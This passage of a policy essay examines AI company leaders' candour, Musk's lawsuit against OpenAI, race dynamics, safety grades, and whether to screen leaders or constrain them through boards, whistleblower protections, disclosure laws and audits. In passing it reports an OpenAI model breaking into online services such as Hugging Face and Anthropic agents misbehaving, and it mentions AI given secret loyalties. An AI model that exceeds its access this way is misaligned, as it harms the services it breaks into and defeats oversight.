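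Altman attributes much of the criticism to his eagerness to avoid conflict, especially early in his career, and says he changed his commitments in good faith because the field changes so quickly. Sue Yoon, a former director, thinks he gets caught up in his own sales pitches and is not a "Machiavellian villain". If she is right, Altman is closer to an overconfident leader than to a bad actor, who deceives knowingly. But when a board has to decide whether a model is safe to release, a false assurance is about as dangerous if the leader believes it as if he is lying.

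Some of Altman's critics also have interests of their own, since Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all went on to start AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Amodei was taking notes years before he had a company to promote, and Toner wasn't a competitor.

Accounts also differ on why Altman left the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2019. Citing interviews with several partners and documents from the time, Farrow and Marantz report that the partners' mistrust pushed him out, and that Paul Graham told colleagues Altman had "been lying to us all the time". Altman denies that anyone fired him. Graham has said publicly that Y Combinator didn't want Altman to leave, only to choose between it and OpenAI. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply moral pressure. Graham's public statements could all be true even if the partners had lost faith in Altman.

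On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It gave no examples, on legal advice. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. An investment firm, Thrive Capital, had been about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and indicated that the deal now depended on his return. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and many of them stood to make millions from that sale. Many were probably sincere in their loyalty, but it is weak evidence about whether the board's complaint was true. Sutskever changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise collapse. Altman returned on 22 November, and Sutskever, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

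The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation, which a law firm carried out. In March 2024, OpenAI published a statement of about 800 words that announced Altman could stay and acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". People involved told Farrow and Marantz that nobody wrote a report. Bret Taylor, one of the new directors, says the review was thorough and independent, and that spoken briefings made a written report unnecessary. He may be right, but without a written report, nobody outside the company can check how thorough or independent the review was.

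### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued the company and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, the end of OpenAI's for-profit status and Altman's removal from the board, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Musk was an awkward champion of the nonprofit because he had demanded majority control in 2017, when the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

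On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding the same day. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk happened before the cutoff dates for his three claims, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman kept his promises.

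Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, but his chances look poor. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh says that losing parties can very rarely appeal a ruling based on a time limit, because time limits are usually clear rules. In the college's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, he also doubts that a court will ever reach the substance of Musk's claims.

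Musk's other cases against OpenAI won't settle the matter either. The appeal xAI filed in July concerns trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A trial due in Texas in March 2027 is about whether OpenAI conspired with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

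### Did Altman speed up AI?

Altman's defenders can point to results. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, credits him with a gift for selling and an unshakable belief in scaling, the idea that AI keeps improving as companies train it with more data and computing power. OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and by early 2026 it had raised more than $120 billion in one round, the largest private funding round in history. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss how he sells the company's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors.

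Other companies also had the technology behind ChatGPT. Google researchers published its underlying design, the transformer, in 2017. Google demonstrated a conversational system called LaMDA in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, but kept it from the general public. In 2022 one of Google's engineers found LaMDA so fluent that he declared it sentient. Anthropic also had a working chatbot in 2022 and held it back. Both companies released chatbots in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

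As with SpaceX's lead in rockets, that gap doesn't measure how much sooner the technology reached people, because Google hurried in response to ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, Google might have waited another year or more, partly to protect its search business and partly out of caution. Somebody would surely have released a good chatbot eventually. ChatGPT plausibly gave the public access to chatbots one or two years sooner, but that is a guess.

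OpenAI's effect on the research itself could be larger, because ChatGPT persuaded investors to spend enormous sums. The size of that effect depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT, which nobody knows. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release the computing power used to train the best systems grew fourfold every year, so that it was 64 times greater after three years. If ChatGPT only made this boom start a year sooner, the progress since then has come a year early. But if computing power would otherwise have kept doubling each year, it would have taken six years to reach the same level, so the head start would be three years and still growing.

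It is less clear how much credit Altman deserves for this. Amodei believed in scaling as firmly as Altman did, and worked on it at OpenAI, so the belief didn't require a reckless leader. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argues that the industry would demand the same scale and speed whoever ran it. That is probably too strong, since Google had the technology and didn't release it. Altman does seem to have been unusually willing to release early and unusually good at raising money. But Fortune (2023) reported that taking Microsoft's investment that January effectively meant handing over control of OpenAI until the company had made enough money.

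It is much harder to see how the alleged deceptions helped. Skipping a safety review might save a few weeks, but telling colleagues conflicting things mostly drove them away, much as William Shockley had driven away his own. Amodei left and built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Mistrust of Altman may have sped up AI by creating more companies to race against, but few of his admirers would want to count that in his favour.

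Speed wasn't obviously a benefit, either. OpenAI has long argued that releasing systems gradually gives society time to adapt, and ChatGPT did make governments pay attention. But it also changed what rivals thought they could get away with. After the release of GPT-4, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote to directors that companies like Google were learning to "deploy faster and ignore safety problems". He was describing Google from the outside, and he had reasons to be pessimistic about his own employer. If he was right, though, OpenAI's speed also reduced the time available for making AI safe.

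### Musk and xAI

Before he helped found OpenAI, Musk warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. By its own account, xAI got a giant data centre in Memphis running in only 122 days. Environmental groups accused the company of powering the site with gas turbines that lacked the required permits, while xAI said it was obeying the law.

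The most serious complaints concern xAI's chatbot, Grok, which is built into Musk's social network, X. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation after people allegedly used Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* that the British regulator Ofcom had also opened one. Two weeks later the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before deploying Grok, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In February French investigators raided X's Paris office and summoned Musk for questioning, as Interaksyon's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny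 for sexualized AI deepfakes* reports. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The women and children in those pictures were outsiders, since many of them had presumably never used Grok. The harm to them brought no benefit, because a chatbot that refuses to undress strangers in pictures is just as useful for medicine or physics. Even someone who thinks Musk brings good technology forward by years has no reason to excuse it.

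Outside experts gave xAI's precautions an F overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure for holding back a model that is too dangerous. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh out of nine companies. It did not answer the institute's survey, so it may do more than the reviewers could see.

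### Getting there before the reckless

Musk worried about AI and then helped to start two companies to build it. Amodei left OpenAI over safety and founded another. One argument for building AI despite such worries is that somebody will soon build a very powerful system whatever any one person does, and its safety will depend partly on who builds it. If careful people refuse to take part, the argument goes, they leave the work to people who are careless.

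VandeHei writes that Amodei thinks he is building something like the atomic bomb and "must get there before the reckless do". Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged colleagues to keep it secret, then helped start the American bomb project because he feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. VandeHei finds it unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman.

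Altman had made much the same argument ten years earlier. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to Fortune, OpenAI "aimed to be everything DeepMind and Google were not". Two years later the founders had begun to distrust one another. Sutskever told Musk that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to give Musk the power to become a dictator himself. When Musk started xAI, he said the world needed an AI that sought the truth, and he didn't trust OpenAI or Google to build it.

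Each of these people thought somebody else was the reckless one, and they can't all have been right. Each new company also added a competitor, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that adding competitors leads everyone to take fewer precautions.

Still, the argument isn't just an excuse. Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful AI, and whichever wins will run a 30% risk of disaster. A careful newcomer would run a risk of only 10% and has a one-in-three chance of winning. Whether it should join depends on what the extra competition does to everyone's precautions:

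| Newcomer's own risk | Rivals' risk once it joins | Overall risk (30% if it stays out) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 40% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 40% | 37% |

If the newcomer stays careful and its rivals don't change, joining makes the world safer. The benefit disappears if its rivals respond by cutting corners until their risk reaches 40%, and joining does harm if the newcomer also cuts corners or was never as careful as it believed. The decision depends on the newcomer's opinion of its own character, and people tend to overrate theirs.

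A defender of Amodei would add that the table leaves out influence. A careful company with one of the best models can study dangers that nobody else can see, and can show rivals that it can take precautions and still compete. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on when it would stop training more powerful models, and OpenAI and Google soon published similar policies. In February 2026, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract as a result.

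But influence can also work in the other direction. In the same month, as it raised $30 billion, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training if it couldn't show that its models were safe. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon had limited effect because OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's ethical limits.

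Anthropic's limits also permit a great deal. After an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. That may well be true, but outsiders who expected a careful company to know how its product was being used in a war would find it a weak answer.

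Szilard's story offers little comfort. He was right that an atomic bomb was possible, but he greatly overestimated how close Germany was to building one. He had started the American project for good reasons, but once it existed, he no longer controlled it. The United States finished its bomb anyway, and Szilard failed to stop it from using the weapon on Japanese cities.

### The slower plan

Hassabis wanted to avoid a race. By VandeHei's account, he expected a lab guided by scientists and world leaders to develop modern AI, and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. His best-known success, AlphaFold, fits that plan and shows that AI can produce large benefits without anyone rushing to release a chatbot. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind gave its predictions away to scientists. The work won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

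The plan could work only while nobody else was able or willing to move faster, and Hassabis had no way to hold rivals back. He also fell behind because he had doubted that scaling would work as well as it did. Others would object that a small group developing AI out of sight is alarming in itself, however scientific its members are, and that fear was behind OpenAI's founding.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis now competes as hard as he can in what VandeHei calls "a race he didn't want". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticize the company. They say that Google DeepMind has effectively dropped earlier commitments to pause, and that it remains unclear who at the company could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

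### Do the differences show?

If leaders' characters mattered a great deal, their companies should behave differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 measures. These are its grades for the five American ones:

| Company | Leader | Overall grade and score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
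| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | C (2.01) | C− | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| xAI | Elon Musk | F (0.65) | F | F |

"Existential safety" means how well a company is preparing to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Amodei's Anthropic and Altman's OpenAI get the same poor grade for it, even though Amodei left OpenAI over its approach to this danger. Overall, Anthropic gets a C+ and OpenAI a C. The gap is widest in governance, where Anthropic is a full letter ahead. The reviewers urge OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers, a power that makes Altman's honesty matter more.

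The gap in scores between OpenAI and xAI is more than four times as large as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. So companies in the same country and the same race can differ a lot, and Musk's choices presumably contribute to the difference. But companies without notorious founders can also score badly. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France scored even lower than xAI, and few people would call their founders ruthless tycoons.

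The grades are only a rough guide because the reviewers knew which company they were judging and relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. The grades therefore reward openness as well as safety, and a company could write an excellent policy and ignore it. The institute warns that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI sound more reassuring than their companies' conduct justifies.

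The companies' changes of course may tell us more than their grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, some of them because competitors might not do the same. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Four very different leaders made similar retreats within a few years, as we would expect if competition influenced them more than their characters did. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down, and Hassabis said he would support a pause, but all of them wanted their rivals, including those in China, to stop at the same time.

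Leaders also don't always act as their reputations would predict. Colleagues accused OpenAI's leader of brushing safety aside, but the company chose to delay a product over safety concerns. In the summer of 2026, one of its models broke into several online services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then said it was slowing the release of its new Astra model because of the model's "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Anthropic, which was founded on caution, had trouble with misbehaving AI agents at around the same time.

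### Whom young Americans trust

TechSpot's article mainly covers an August 2026 poll by CNBC and Generation Lab, which asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. No leader was trusted by a majority, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, followed by Altman (31%), Musk (30%) and Zuckerberg (29%). Sundar Pichai of Google got 26% and Amodei 24%. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir came last, with 21% and 19%. The poll did not ask about Hassabis.

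Amodei's company has the best safety grade of the five, yet fewer young people trust him than trust Musk, whose company has the worst. The experts who gave the grades could be wrong, or young people may distrust anyone who repeatedly warns that his own product is dangerous. A simpler explanation is that many of them have barely heard of Amodei, and people seldom say they trust someone they don't know. The difference is also only a few points, which could easily be chance.

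Public trust is therefore a poor way to identify careful leaders. The poll also fits badly with Horowitz and Danco's idea that everyday use gives a company a right to operate, since young people can use a chatbot every day without trusting the person who sells it. When asked who should set the rules for AI, 40% chose the federal government, 36% chose an independent body of experts, and only 8% wanted no regulation.

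## Choosing trustworthy leaders or constraining whoever leads

One way to make frontier AI safer is to keep untrustworthy people from running the companies that build it, which depends on judging people correctly. Perhaps psychologists or regulators could tell which leaders are careful, even if the public can't. Another way is to assume that some untrustworthy people will get the job anyway and to limit what any leader can do, which depends on finding out what leaders are doing.

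### The case for screening leaders

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made the best-known case for screening in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of the dark triad traits or on sadism (taking pleasure in other people's pain). Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Very few reckless founders are like this, but Althaus and Baumann are worried about rare people who could do extreme harm.

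They argue that malevolent people often rise to power, partly because they want it more than others do, and have caused some of history's worst disasters. Advanced technology could make the harm permanent. Stalin's rule ended when he died, but a dictator with AI far better than anyone else's might never lose power. A malevolent leader of an AI project would also be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

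Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to these dangers is fairly weak, and that ideology may have mattered more. They reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. But Khrushchev's colleagues, who had lived through Stalin's purges, kept enough power to remove him in 1964, so constraints as well as character may have made his rule milder.

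The most dangerous people are also hard to spot. Impulsive people tend to get caught, while equally callous people with good self-control may never see a psychiatrist or a judge. Experienced politicians can misjudge them too. Winston Churchill said "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin" even though he recognized that Neville Chamberlain had trusted Hitler for far too long.

Althaus and Baumann therefore want psychologists to develop tests that people can't fake. A clever liar can fake the answers to a questionnaire. Former colleagues are harder to fool, though a manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day show whether someone feels distress or pleasure at the sight of suffering, but that would take a lot of scientific progress. Althaus and Baumann compare such tests to a top-secret security clearance, which involves interviews with former spouses and neighbours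 and would be intolerably intrusive for an ordinary job.

The US military assesses the people who control its weapons of mass destruction, and Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership, thinks AI executives need similar scrutiny. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), written just after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, he argues that executives who make "dark decisions" should lose the right to work at AI companies.

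Watkins includes a questionnaire to illustrate the criteria, though he stresses that it is not a real test. Some statements, such as "I seldom think about the effects of my actions on others", are clearly relevant. But another is "I worry a lot about making mistakes", which many people would consider an excellent quality in someone about to release a dangerous system. Combining anxiety with lack of empathy in one test could screen out the people it is meant to find.

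### How existing character tests work

British banks already need permission to appoint their leaders. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, decide whether a candidate is "fit and proper", a test of honesty, competence and personal finances. They look at references, criminal records and past dealings with regulators, and sometimes interview the candidate. They rarely refuse anyone formally, partly because weak candidates tend to withdraw first, so nobody knows how many people the test keeps out.

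Some poor choices have passed the test. An earlier regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. Three years later, after the bank had run into serious trouble, he told a parliamentary committee that it had £3 billion of assets, when the correct figure was £47 billion.

The system did better with Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, but only after the event. In 2019 Barclays told the FCA that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley's former employer, JPMorgan, then handed over emails that suggested otherwise. The FCA decided that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter and banned him from senior posts in finance, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Staley denied misleading anyone. The regulators relied on his old emails, which probably gave them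 more evidence than any personality test would have.

American nuclear law also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider an applicant's character when it decides whether to grant a licence, and opponents can challenge the applicant at a hearing. The best-known dispute followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators had cheated in their licensing exams, and the operating company pleaded guilty or no contest to seven charges connected with falsified leak tests. In 1985 the commission still voted four to one to let the undamaged reactor restart, after the owner had put a new organisation in charge. Outright refusals on grounds of character seem to be very rare.

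The military programme that Watkins admires removes people much more often. In the late 1970s, it disqualified 4–5% of people with nuclear duties each year, often for drug or alcohol problems. But it does not cover the president, who can order a nuclear attack. Screening people who need someone else's permission to do their jobs is much easier than screening the person at the top.

### What an imperfect test can do

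Even a good test would make many mistakes, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates to lead AI companies are dangerous. A test flags 80% of them, but it also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Dangerous candidates may also learn to answer as a harmless person would:

| Test | Dangerous candidates flagged | Harmless candidates flagged | Share of those who pass who are dangerous |
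|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Nobody fakes it | 16 | 98 | 0.5% |
| Half the dangerous candidates fake it | 9 | 98 | 1.2% |
| All the dangerous candidates fake it | 2 | 98 | 2.0% |

If nobody fakes the test, it removes more than three-quarters of the danger, but only 16 of the 114 people it flags (14%) are dangerous. A company with plenty of good candidates could reasonably turn all 114 away, but a 14% chance would be a poor reason to remove somebody who already runs a company well. A hiring test also misses founders such as Altman, Musk and Amodei, because nobody interviewed them before they founded a company.

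The figures improve if dangerous people are more common among those who seek power. If they made up 10% of candidates, nearly half of those flagged would be dangerous. But the people best at faking the tests are probably the ones we most need to catch, and tests that are harder to fake tend to be less accurate in other ways. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the measurement errors and the unfairness of judging people by traits they can't change.

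They also warn that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. If officials had had the power to declare executives unfit when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over military uses of its model, they might have found it hard to resist using that power against the company's leaders. A rule that applies to every company is harder to abuse in this way than a judgment about one person's psychology, although officials can enforce rules selectively too.

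Later work puts more weight on limiting power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours controlling access to the computing power behind advanced AI, protecting models from theft and preventing AI-assisted coups. These measures don't require identifying fanatics in advance.

### Overconfident executives under closer watch

Defenders of bold founders worry that close supervision would remove the boldness along with the recklessness. Economists got a chance to test this when the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The act required listed companies to have an audit committee of only independent directors, and it made executives certify the accounts. New stock-exchange rules also required most of a company's directors to be independent.

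Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, used about 22,000 yearly records of American companies from 1992 to 2012. They measured chief executives' confidence with a version of the stock-options test, then compared how much confident executives and other executives changed their behaviour after the law.

Before the law, confident chief executives invested more than others in their industry. About three-quarters of that difference disappeared afterwards. Comparing each company only with itself at other times gives a fall of 63%. Confident executives' companies also became less risky and paid larger dividends, and their takeovers did better in the long run.

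The companies gained value as well. A chief executive's confidence had no clear link with the company's market value before the law, but the link was positive afterwards. Investors had also valued research spending less when the chief executive was overconfident, and they stopped doing so after the law. Oversight therefore seems to have reduced the losses from overconfidence while keeping some of its benefits, at least for shareholders. The researchers published a later version as *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015).

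Other things changed around 2002, including the end of the dotcom boom, so the researchers ran two checks. First, companies that already met the new standards showed hardly any of these changes, which suggests that the law caused the changes. But only about a third of the records included whether a company already complied, and a real change is easier to miss in a smaller sample. Second, the least confident quarter of chief executives did not cut their investment or risk-taking, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that rules aimed at reckless leaders will hold back careful ones.

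Some of the improvement was also cosmetic. Karla Johnstone and two colleagues found that companies with overconfident chief executives kept inflating their reported earnings after the law, partly through accounting choices and partly by holding down spending (Wisconsin School of Business, *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?*, 2015). This weakens the evidence about profits, but it doesn't explain why the executives took fewer risks or made better takeovers.

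It is also unclear whether the law prevented any inventions. Galasso and Simcoe linked overconfident chief executives to more patents, so supervision that curbs their risk-taking could lead to fewer discoveries. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, predicted from their model that the law would give investors more precise information but reduce investment. A company's market value also does not include harm to outsiders, which matters more in AI than shareholders' gains or losses.

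### How a chief executive wins over a board

Oversight works only if the overseers are willing to disagree. Christopher Tuggle and three colleagues studied this using transcripts of board meetings, which outsiders rarely see. Their sample covered 88 listed American companies and 197 chief executives from 1994 to 2015 (Dolan, 2024, *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*). They used software to measure how positively directors talked about taking risks.

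Boards with narcissistic chief executives talked about risk more favourably, and boards that did so spent more on risky projects. The link between narcissism and favourable talk was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board. A chair can set the agenda, decide who speaks and invite outside experts who are likely to agree. Strategic Management Society's *Understanding How CEO Narcissism Can Shape Risk Taking* adds that a chair can also choose a meeting place that may make directors more receptive, such as a tropical resort in winter.

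The study measured narcissism with the same kind of index as earlier research, so it has the same weaknesses. Favourable talk isn't necessarily a mistake, because some risks are worth taking. Only 88 of more than 1,900 companies had suitable data, so those 88 may not be typical.

Even so, the transcripts help explain why independent directors sometimes fail to restrain anyone. A director can have no other connection to the company and still owe the seat to the chief executive. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which narcissistic chief executives tried to recruit directors with personalities like their own. More than half of the years the transcripts cover came after Sarbanes-Oxley, so we shouldn't assume the law solved this problem. It would probably help if someone other than the chief executive chaired the board and directors could hire their own experts.

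### If an AI leader lied

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells everyone that a new model has passed a safety review that never took place. Each of the main constraints gives somebody a chance to expose the lie or punish it:

| Constraint | Who might discover the lie | What could follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit or trust | Directors who ask for the records | Dismissal or a halted release | In place at OpenAI and Anthropic |
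| Whistleblower protection | An employee who knows the truth | A report to the authorities | In force in California |
| Disclosure law | A regulator | A fine | In force in California and the EU |
| Liability | Victims' lawyers | Damages after the harm | General law only |
| Outside audit | An auditor with access to the files | A finding that the company broke the rules | Illinois, from January 2028 |

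OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the foundation to keep a safety committee that can stop a release. They also required directors to put the mission first and disregard shareholders' profits when deciding questions of safety and security. Musk's lawsuit failed to undo the restructuring.

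These powers are strong on paper, and a director who asked for the missing review could quickly expose the lie. But when the conditions took effect, every member of the foundation's board except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had the legal power to do so, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days.

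Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect most of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. Meta has no comparable body that can overrule Mark Zuckerberg.

Directors may not think to ask for the review unless an employee tips them off. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But late amendments narrowed the protection, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It now covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered the lie would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects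 people who report a suspected crime or breach of the rules.

AI could weaken this protection further by replacing the people who might speak up. A leader who can carry out a plan with an obedient AI and a few engineers, instead of 200, has far fewer people to worry about. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could use AI to give a company's systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. It recommends that developers make their systems obey the law and refuse to help with such schemes.

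SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, as ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) summarises. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, so our chief executive would be breaking it. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A sincere but overconfident leader might therefore escape a penalty, unless a court decided that no reasonable person could have believed the claim.

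California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. If launching a month early is worth $100 million to a company, that fine would not deter it, even if the state caught every company that lied. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union (EU) can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers to publish technical documentation and places extra duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, including for giving it misleading information, which would be up to $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

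Disclosure works only if somebody checks companies' claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets the government verify their claims, but the report says the state still needs to strengthen its ability to verify them.

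Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and must report whether the company substantially complied with the rules. An auditor who asked for the missing safety review would learn that it didn't exist. The fines are again small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

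The audit has two other weaknesses. It checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The company also hires and pays the auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for other services than for auditing, which gave it a strong reason not to challenge Enron. Sarbanes-Oxley later banned accounting firms from selling many such services to companies they audit. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would go beyond yearly visits by stationing independent auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

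Liability could make lying much more expensive, and shareholder lawsuits offer some evidence that it changes behaviour. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, found that overconfident executives were more likely to attract such lawsuits and seemed to become more careful afterwards. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for some disasters. Later bills in other states left out such liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. California's SB 53 also lost liability provisions before becoming law, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

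All three state laws fine the company, so a leader who lied might lose nothing personally. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for safety reports, or a ban like the one the FCA imposed on Staley, would combine the two strategies. It would keep dishonest people out of powerful jobs based on what they had done rather than on guesses about their personalities.

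### The cost to careful leaders

A careful leader may fairly object to waiting for an audit that only a reckless one needs. The break-even rule for risks to outsiders roughly shows when the wait is worthwhile. If a technology brings benefits of $10 billion a year, a month's delay costs about $830 million. If a disaster would cost $3 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least about 0.03 percentage points.

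Suppose only one company in five is reckless, and the audit does not make the other four safer. The audit must then cut the reckless company's risk by about 0.14 points to justify delaying all five. That is a small reduction if the danger is real, but an ineffective audit would not achieve it. Rules that delay a product by years, or stop small companies from starting, would have to reduce risk by much more. Illinois partly avoids this problem by requiring audits only from developers with revenue above $500 million.

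Not all of the companies object to such laws. OpenAI endorsed the approach that California, New York and Illinois share, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support may be sincere, but a large company can also more easily accept rules that barely slow it down. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

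### Rivals who won't accept the rules

A country's rules apply to foreign developers that sell there, so some critics are only partly right that constraints at home will hand the lead to less scrupulous developers abroad. European rules, for example, apply to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, since developers will want to operate in all three states. But none of these laws can stop a foreign company or government from building a dangerous system for use in its own country.

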